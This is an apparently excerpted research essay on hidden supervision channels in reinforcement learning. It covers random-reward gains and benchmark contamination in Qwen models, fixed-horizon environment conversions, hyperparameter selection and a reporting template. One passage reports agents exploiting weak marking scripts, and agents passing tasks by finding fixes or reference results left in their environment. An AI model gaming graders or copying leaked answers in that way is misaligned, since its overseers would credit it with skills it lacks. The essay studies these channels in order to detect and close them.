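If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. When coin tosses decide the rewards, each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalised ones are then correct too.

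Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards could push a model in a consistent direction because of clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its starting value. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores further rewards for that token but still applies penalties, so random rewards push it back down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores penalties but still applies rewards, so random rewards push it back up. A token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so it gets only the upward push. Over many updates, the model should do more of what it was already likely to do.

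For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, an increase equal to roughly half of the observed gain.

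Shao and colleagues also produced the habit without any training, by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. These results are good evidence that the ability was already in the first model, though they don't show that clipping brought it out.

The evidence on clipping conflicts. In the original experiments, the gain appeared with clipping but not in three runs that each avoided clipping in a different way. However, results from further runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some runs improved by chance. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues nevertheless present clipping as the explanation.

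Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with random rewards and got the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping, and some declined with it. In their measurements, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

That calculation isn't decisive, because with random rewards the ordinary part of each update points in a different direction each time and averages out, while the part due to clipping may push in the same direction for hundreds of updates. The training runs are better evidence, and they suggest that clipping isn't necessary for the gain.

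### Test problems seen in pretraining

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. If that text included the test problems and their solutions, training with any reward might help the model recall them.

To look for this, Wu and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems completed exactly.

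| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen model, its score was 2.0%. Nobody can solve a problem from its first half unless the missing half is easy to guess, so the model had almost certainly seen many of the older problems.

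The gains from random rewards follow a similar pattern. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better than the other reward types, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues then generated new problems called RandomCalculation, each a random arithmetic expression that takes a set number of steps to evaluate. They trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate runs for 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random ones gave no reliable improvement, and inverted ones quickly ruined it. We would expect this pattern if the model depended on the feedback.

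However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they need only long arithmetic and their answers have many decimal places. The model almost never got an answer exactly right, so the researchers had to give partial credit for close answers. A habit such as writing code might help with competition problems but do little for these. The experiment therefore shows that random rewards don't work everywhere, but it doesn't prove that memorised problems caused the gains on MATH-500.

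In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside language models by measuring how well they predicted text during training with wrong-answer rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama got worse at both. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and identified layers 18 to 20 as where answer retrieval begins. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower scores on the contaminated benchmarks.

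Yan and colleagues treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This favours their conclusion, because it also counts any question the model had learned to solve by reasoning. Their results make recall a convincing explanation for many of these questions, but can't show that it explains all of them.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose the model writes G answers and n of them are correct. They define the damage as the part of the total advantage that correct answers should have received but did not, and show that its average is

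n × (G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are. Its variance shrinks in the same proportion. This fits their finding that training was smoother for models that started around 70% than for those that started around 50%.

But the formula explains stability better than improvement. Perfect rewards would give correct answers a total advantage of n × (G − n) / G, the same amount as the average damage, so the damage cancels it completely. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain, and on average the rewards still give neither model any information about which answers are right.

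Chen and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on a stronger model's output improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not, although it may also have seen the test problems. They conclude that contamination does not account for the gains. The Qwen result suggests that having seen the problems is not enough to produce gains. But the Llama result can't show that it is unnecessary, because the paper reports signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both that model's base and its teacher.

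### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested two copies of OLMo-2, a model whose makers published copies saved throughout its training, on synthetic arithmetic problems that it can't have memorised. One copy came from the end of pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after the start of "mid-training", a stage that uses better and more task-focused text.

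Both copies trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards and differed only in what they had learned before. The table gives the results of 16 runs per row, in percent and percentage points.

| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
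| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later copy gained more from either set of answers, so its advantage came from its earlier training, not from the quality of the answers. Since the problems were new, contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards.

In the second row, the best run with random rewards rose by 66.5 points, from 13.5 to 80.0. The average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, or 72 in total, so the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each on average. Picking the best run by its test score would also use the answer key, because choosing one of 16 runs can supply up to four bits of information that the rewards did not contain. This may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable gain on their own synthetic problems.

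In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and finish with a number. A mid-training copy that started at 20.5% peaked at 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. The model had no problem to solve in either case, so the useful information must have come from the instruction, a simple hidden channel that indicated what sort of task to prepare for.

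### Where the information came from

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the cause of the random-reward gains as still contested. The explanations also overlap, since clipping could strengthen memorised answers as easily as the habit of writing code. Wu and colleagues' own account combines clipping with memorisation. On present evidence, low starting scores and memorised problems probably explain much of the gain on MATH-500, but the OLMo-2 results show that similar gains can occasionally occur without memorised problems.

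On all of these accounts, the model had most of what it needed before reinforcement learning began. The hidden source is prior training, so no change to the environment would remove it. The control has to vary the model or the problems instead, by using several model families and problems written after the models' training data was collected.

Gupta and Joshi also report a flipped-label test of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When 50% were flipped, the model failed to learn, so it did depend on the rewards.

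This makes the choice of model important for the whole field. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Results from the Qwen versions that had seen the test problems may be weak evidence of how a new reward would work elsewhere.

### Answers left in the task environment

Language models also work as agents that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. This brings back an older kind of channel, in which the environment itself contains the answer. For example, a benchmark might ask an agent to fix a known bug in a copy of a software project. If the copy includes later versions of the project, it also contains the actual fix. Similarly, a scientific computing task might come with the reference results that the marking program uses. An agent that finds the fix or the reference results can pass without doing the work the benchmark is supposed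 to measure.

This differs from a weak marking program, which accepts wrong solutions. A copied repair is correct, so stricter tests would not catch it.

Most of the published measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect concern weak or exploitable marking rather than leftover answers. In one set of agent tasks marked by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the marking at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Tightening the marking in such tasks cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the agents' success rate, which would have fallen if the repair had also made the tasks harder. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors in marking affect agents during training.

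*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows how to measure such an effect on simpler programming problems. Each problem had two sets of tests, the original and a stricter one. The researchers trained models with each set, keeping the model, problems, random seeds and computing budget the same. They did this for three model families with five seeds each. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, about half of it for incorrect code. Ability on unseen problems did not measurably change, so the reward curve alone would have overstated the models' progress.

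The same design works for leftover answers, with the original environment in one group and a cleaned copy in the other. Logs of what the agent opened are useful but can't replace this comparison. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and, according to the logs, opened a later version of the project in 12 of those 60. In the cleaned environment it solves 55. The leak then accounted for about 5 of the solved tasks, not 12, because the agent could have solved the other 7 without it. If the agent also did worse on the 48 tasks it had solved without opening a later version, the cleaning probably removed something it legitimately needed, such as the project's earlier history.

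Even after the files are cleaned, the model may have seen the repair in pretraining. For a public project, the bug report and its solution may have been online for years. An auditor can test for this as Wu and colleagues did, by giving the model only part of the bug report and no access to the code. If the model can still reproduce the repair, deleting the later versions removed only one of two sources of the answer.

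## Closing a channel and reporting what remains

Deleting the later versions of a software project has little downside, because an agent that fixes bugs honestly doesn't need them. Most other repairs have more of a downside, because they also change how the agent practises. The table lists the main repairs in order of preference for a researcher who wants to claim that an agent learned from feedback alone.

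| Repair | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task that never had the channel | HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run to the time limit | Few such tasks exist |
| Change the environment so that the signal no longer depends on the agent's behaviour | A fixed horizon, or a mask over the score | Slower learning and new baseline runs |
| Hide the signal but keep the event behind it | An Atari game that restarts without an end flag | The agent still observes the restart |
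| Correct the learner's bias | A learned reward for the absorbing state | The designer still decides which states end an episode |
| Leave the channel open, declare it and measure it | A control run with a constant reward | A weaker claim |

An engineer who only wants a working robot could reasonably start at the bottom.

### Converting a task to a fixed horizon

For the cart and pole, the conversion goes as follows:

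1. Choose one length for every episode, such as 200 steps.
2. Turn off the rule that ends the episode when the pole leans too far. The pole then falls and stays down while the clock runs on. For simulated robots, Dsouza notes, the fixed-horizon versions do this by setting an option called `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false.
3. Keep the end flag false at every step and return an empty "info" dictionary.
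4. Reset the cart after step 200, and make sure that the training code treats this as a truncation.
5. Check the true reward. If the original code adds 1 for every step without looking at the pole, every policy now scores 200.
6. Train on a constant positive reward and a constant negative one. Neither agent should now balance the pole better than an untrained one.

Some programs can't continue after an ending because the game has nothing beyond it. For these, the seals project offers a wrapper that simulates the remaining steps. According to seals' *Utilities* page, after the first ending the wrapper stops passing the agent's actions to the environment and returns the same observation at every later step. By default, this is the last real observation, and the reward is zero.

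The default reward of zero keeps the true score comparable with the original task. In MountainCar, where each step earns −1, a car that reaches the top after 110 steps still scores −110. But zero is the wrong reward for training. Suppose the reward model outputs 0.1 at every step and the wrapper replaces that output with zero after a fall. Balancing for 200 steps earns 20 and falling after 10 steps earns 1, so the agent has the same incentive to balance as before, even though the end flag never changed. The reward model therefore has to score the frozen steps too.

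Freezing also preserves part of the designer's rule. The cart might have been able to bring a pole leaning by 13 degrees back upright, but freezing prevents this. Letting the physics continue avoids the problem.

A second wrapper in seals starts a new attempt as soon as one ends and hides the end flag. This saves practice time but leaves the jump back to the start visible. Like the Farama Foundation's tool, the wrapper also keeps the old attempt's last observation in "info", where training code could read it.

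### What the conversion changes for the learner

The returns of bad policies change most. In the earlier cart-and-pole example, a policy that dropped the pole had a return of 0.5 when the episode ended and −37.5 when it continued. Settings that worked for the old range of returns may not work for the new one, so the benchmark agent trained on the true reward also needs new runs in the converted task.

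Learning also slows because the agent gets fewer attempts. If an untrained agent drops the pole after 10 steps, 100,000 training steps contain 10,000 attempts when episodes end at the drop, but only 500 when every episode lasts 200 steps.

Labelling can have the same problem. The pole is down for 95% of those 200 steps, so if the experimenter picked short clips at random, both clips would show a fallen pole about 90% of the time. Only around 70 of 700 comparisons would involve any balancing. Christiano and colleagues instead chose pairs for which several reward models made different predictions, which probably avoids many of these ties. Shortening episodes to 50 steps also helps and allows 2,000 attempts on the same training budget, but balancing for 50 steps is an easier task.

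Dsouza points out that in tasks with a goal, the fixed-horizon versions leave the set of actions unchanged, so the best action after success is unclear. If the environment is frozen at that point, every action is equally good. This can still confuse an imitation method, because the expert's recordings stop at the goal and the researcher has to fill in the missing steps. If the filler is "do nothing" and the agent happens to press left, the discriminator can distinguish the agent from the expert by a difference unrelated to the task. One method that Dsouza mentions records a zero action for every step in the absorbing state.

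If the physics simulation keeps running after the car reaches the hilltop, staying there becomes part of the task. The researcher then has to tell the labellers whether a car that reaches the top and rolls back down has succeeded.

### Penalties that bring the supervision back

A researcher who stops episodes from ending when the robot falls may want another way to discourage falling. Christiano and colleagues used a penalty that reached the agent only through the comparisons. Subtracting 1 from the policy's reward for every step the robot spends on the ground would be simpler, but it would bypass the comparisons and reopen the channel.

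Suppose the feedback carries no information and the reward model outputs zero everywhere. With the direct penalty, a robot that falls after 10 of 200 steps gets a total reward of −190, while one that stays up gets 0. The agent can therefore learn to stand without any comparisons. The old rule of ending the episode when the robot fell helped less, because it favours standing only if the other rewards are mostly positive.

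Even when a penalty reaches the agent through a synthetic oracle, the designer has to choose its size. Suppose a robot moves forward in one clip, earning 3 points, and then falls, while in another it stands still and earns 0.5. If the penalty for falling is 1, the oracle prefers the first clip by 2 to 0.5, but if the penalty is 5, it prefers the second. A report should therefore include the size of the penalty and where it enters. Human labellers don't need a number, but their instructions may describe how bad a fall is.

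### Making the safe choice the default

The *imitation* library stops with an error if someone tries to use a variable-horizon task to train the adversarial imitation methods GAIL and AIRL or the preference method of Christiano and colleagues. It exempts behavioural cloning and DAgger, which trains on an expert's actions in states the learner has reached. Both learn from single transitions instead of whole episodes, so they cannot exploit information from an episode's length. They can still benefit if someone selected the recordings by length.

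Users can switch the check off by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The documentation lists three situations where this may be appropriate:

- studying the bias that variable horizons introduce
- testing that the software still runs on such tasks
- training on a complex task with a trivial ending, such as the Rubik's cube example, provided that the researchers prominently disclose the ending

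The developers do not plan to improve their algorithms' performance on variable-horizon tasks, because "it would not represent real progress". An error is more useful than a warning here because the override stays in the code, where readers of published code can search for it. But the check covers only episode length, so a task that shows its score on the screen would pass.

The library's sister project, seals, supplies two kinds of environments that pass the check for better reasons (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020, *seals User Guide*). Some are small diagnostic tasks, including the EarlyTerm pair from *DERAIL*. Others are "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks, from which the developers removed side channels such as episode boundaries and displayed scores.

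The renovation also adds information, because the observations should include everything needed to compute the true reward. The score can still be hidden. A robot's position is used to compute the reward for walking, but like Hopper's speed reading, it doesn't reveal which direction the trainers want.

The renovation is less complete for Atari than for the simulated robots. According to HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the Atari games have episodes of constant length, but most still show the agent the score. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* lists score masking for seven Atari environments. A paper that uses seals should therefore report the version, the environment and whether the score was masked.

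### Would the information exist in deployment?

Real tasks also have endings and displays. A delivery robot's run ends if it falls down the stairs, and a car has a speedometer. A test without these features is easier to interpret but may be less like the agent's eventual job.

This objection is right about some channels. A reasonable rule is that an agent may use such information if the researchers declare it and it would also exist where people intend to use the method. For a method meant to teach new tasks, the information must be available before anyone has written a reward for the new task. Under this rule, a robot learning a new way of walking could use a sensor that detects falls, but not an `is_success` field, because somebody has to program that field for each task.

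However, the fall sensor would not be acceptable for every task. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper robot to do backflips. A rule that ended the episode whenever the robot tipped over would have interrupted every flip and given the agent a hint about the wrong behaviour, though the same rule can be a realistic feature of another task.

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar rule in a 2021 competition to build agents for the video game *Minecraft*. Participants could use any technique, but they could not extract extra data from the simulator. In a discussion of *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the organisers explained that a real-world system could not read off the state of physical reality. The organisers allowed hand-written rewards if they worked from what the agent could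 observe, because designers of real systems know the task in advance.

If it is unclear whether a channel would exist in deployment, the two-by-two design gives results for both cases.

### The channel through the experimenters

An environment with no hidden supervision doesn't help if the researchers use the true reward to choose the algorithm's settings, when to stop training, or which checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) to report.

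Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, using behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and a method called PWIL. For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of settings with five random seeds each. They then simulated researchers who each try 25 combinations and keep the one that looks best by some measure.

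When the simulated researchers selected by true return, every method matched or beat the expert on almost all tasks. Some cloned policies did significantly better than the expert they copied, which Hussenot and colleagues consider an artefact of the selection. When the selection used measures that don't require the true reward, all three methods did much worse on four tasks with a robot hand. Published scores chosen by true return can therefore seriously overstate how well a method would work where no reward exists.

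The best substitute was the distance between the states the agent visited and those the expert visited. Hussenot and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. When they used it to choose both the method and its settings, the agents' returns were similar to the expert's, on average, on the walking and robot-hand tasks. Comparing the agent's actions with the expert's was less reliable because it ignores where those actions lead.

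Another approach is to choose the settings on a task that has a reward and use them on one that does not. The table shows the results when the first task was Hopper. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the expert.

| Task | Cloning, tuned on the task itself | Cloning, tuned on Hopper | Adversarial, tuned on the task itself | Adversarial, tuned on Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
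| Walker2d | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Opening a door | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |

Adversarial imitation looks better than cloning on four of the five tasks if researchers tune on each task's own reward, and worse on four of five if they tune on Hopper. Tuning on several tasks helped, but tuning by state distance on the task itself still worked better.

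Choosing one of 25 combinations gives the experimenter at most 4.6 bits of information about the task, but that can be enough to matter. Hussenot and colleagues varied the reward formula, among other settings, for adversarial imitation, so a researcher who picks the formula by true return may be supplying the sign of the reward, the one bit that some variable-horizon tasks require.

Preference learning usually has no expert recordings to compare states with. Accuracy on unseen comparisons is a poor guide, as Tien and colleagues showed with a reaching task. It is better to have the labellers compare videos of the finished policies. Choosing one of 25 policies in a knockout tournament takes 24 comparisons, or 120 if each match gets five votes. These comparisons are human feedback, so researchers can use them as long as they include them in the total they report.

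Choosing a checkpoint without the true reward is still difficult. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) studies this problem for robots trained on demonstrations, where testing every checkpoint on real hardware would take too long. The method scores a policy by how well its actions match those in successful recordings held out from training. It tolerates small differences, and the tolerance depends on how much the recorded actions vary in similar situations. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the method averages the running products of these scores. If four steps score 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, the running products are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.75. If the mistake comes first, all four products are 0.5, and so is their average. An early mistake lowers the average more because the robot would probably never have reached the later situations.

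Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints per training run on eight simulated tasks. With held-out demonstrations, their method's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by actual success, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary validation loss and −0.22 for the average squared error in the actions. The 95% interval for the validation loss runs from 0.01 to 0.93, so their method's advantage over it is uncertain. Some of their tests used successful attempts by trained policies instead of demonstrations. This requires judging which attempts succeeded, so a researcher who does it should declare those judgments too.

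### A competition without a programmed reward

If a task has no programmed reward, nobody can use one for tuning. The BASALT proposal argues that standard benchmarks often reveal the desired behaviour, citing the curiosity-driven Atari agents and the Hopper agent trained with a constant reward, both described earlier. The organisers chose *Minecraft* because players pursue many different goals in it, so the environment alone gives little indication of which goal the trainers have in mind. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset built from the competition, also argues that human feedback is not critical for identifying the task in most standard benchmarks.

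The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. For each task, participants received a short description in English and recordings of people doing it. To score the agents, contractors watched videos of two at a time and decided which had done better. This took thousands of comparisons, which a programmed reward doesn't need.

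Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the three winners. Their average scores were close, at 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, compared with −0.21 for the organisers' cloning baseline.

The winning team, KAIROS, trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labelled pictures, trained its agent to navigate from the recordings and scripted the remaining behaviour by hand. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the episode whenever the classifier gave a high probability that the agent was in a cave. The rules allowed this, but much of the agent's knowledge of the task came from its programmers, so its win is not evidence that an agent can learn such tasks from feedback alone.

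The second team, Obsidian, used only the recordings. Its agent tended to end episodes too early, so the team let it end one only when its confidence passed a threshold. The third team, NotYourRL, followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues but generated its preferences automatically, assuming that human clips were better than the agent's, the agent's were better than random play, and later clips were better than earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained by imitation alone. If the team hadn't compared the agent with and without the reward model, it might have credited the reward model with skills the agent had learned by imitation.

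The organisers read the leading teams' training code and retrained their agents, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, to check that the retrained agents behaved like the submitted ones. One organiser conceded in the BASALT discussion that a team could still use internal details of the simulator to choose its settings and then write those settings into its code. Retraining would not reveal this, because the settings would look like any others.

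### A reporting template

Researchers can use a short form to state what they claim and what might undermine it. The example below is for an invented experiment in which a simulated cart learns to park in a marked bay.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cart learned to park from 600 human comparisons of two-second clips, when starting within five metres of the bay. Six contractors gave the comparisons after reading a one-paragraph description. |
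| Inventory | Camera image, parking counter on the screen, end flag, `is_success` field, resets, starting positions, instructions, algorithm settings, choice of final policy |
| Closed channels | Every episode lasts 300 steps, and the cart can drive out of the bay again. The end flag is constant and the "info" dictionary is empty. A mask hides the counter from the policy, the reward model and the labellers. The reported policy is always the last one. |
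| Open channels | All starting positions are near the bay. The settings come from a driving task with a known reward. |
| Control scores | Parked at the last step, average of ten runs: real feedback 78%, shuffled labels 9%, inverted labels 1%, constant positive reward 8%, constant negative reward 7%, untrained policy 7%, true reward 91%. With the original ending restored: real feedback 88%, constant negative reward 61%. |
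| Remaining doubt | Real feedback beats shuffled labels by 69 points (95% interval 58 to 80). Nobody has tested more distant starts or settings chosen without a reward. |

The researchers should write the claim and the inventory before training, because afterwards it is tempting to describe whatever the agent used as declared feedback. They may still have to narrow the claim later, as the words about five metres do here.

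The researchers closed that channel because, with the original ending, an agent given a constant reward reached 61% without any feedback. The agent given real feedback scored 88% with that ending and 78% once the channel was closed. The lower score is much better evidence that the agent learned from feedback.

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a similar document, the model info sheet, for research that uses machine learning to make scientific claims. In it, researchers must argue that their training and test data are properly separate, that every feature the model uses is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the claim is about. The inventory above serves the same purpose as the argument about features, and the question about deployment resembles the argument about the population. Researchers who choose a policy by its true score fail to separate training from testing, because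 they use the test to build the policy they are testing.

The main addition here is the row of control scores, which can show that the researchers who filled in the form were wrong. Their argument that a feature is legitimate depends on their own judgment, and they can be as sincere and as mistaken as von Osten was.

Readers can't check either document for errors without the code. Publishing the configuration files of the actual runs with the form would let them settle in minutes questions like the one about Christiano and colleagues' life-loss wrapper.
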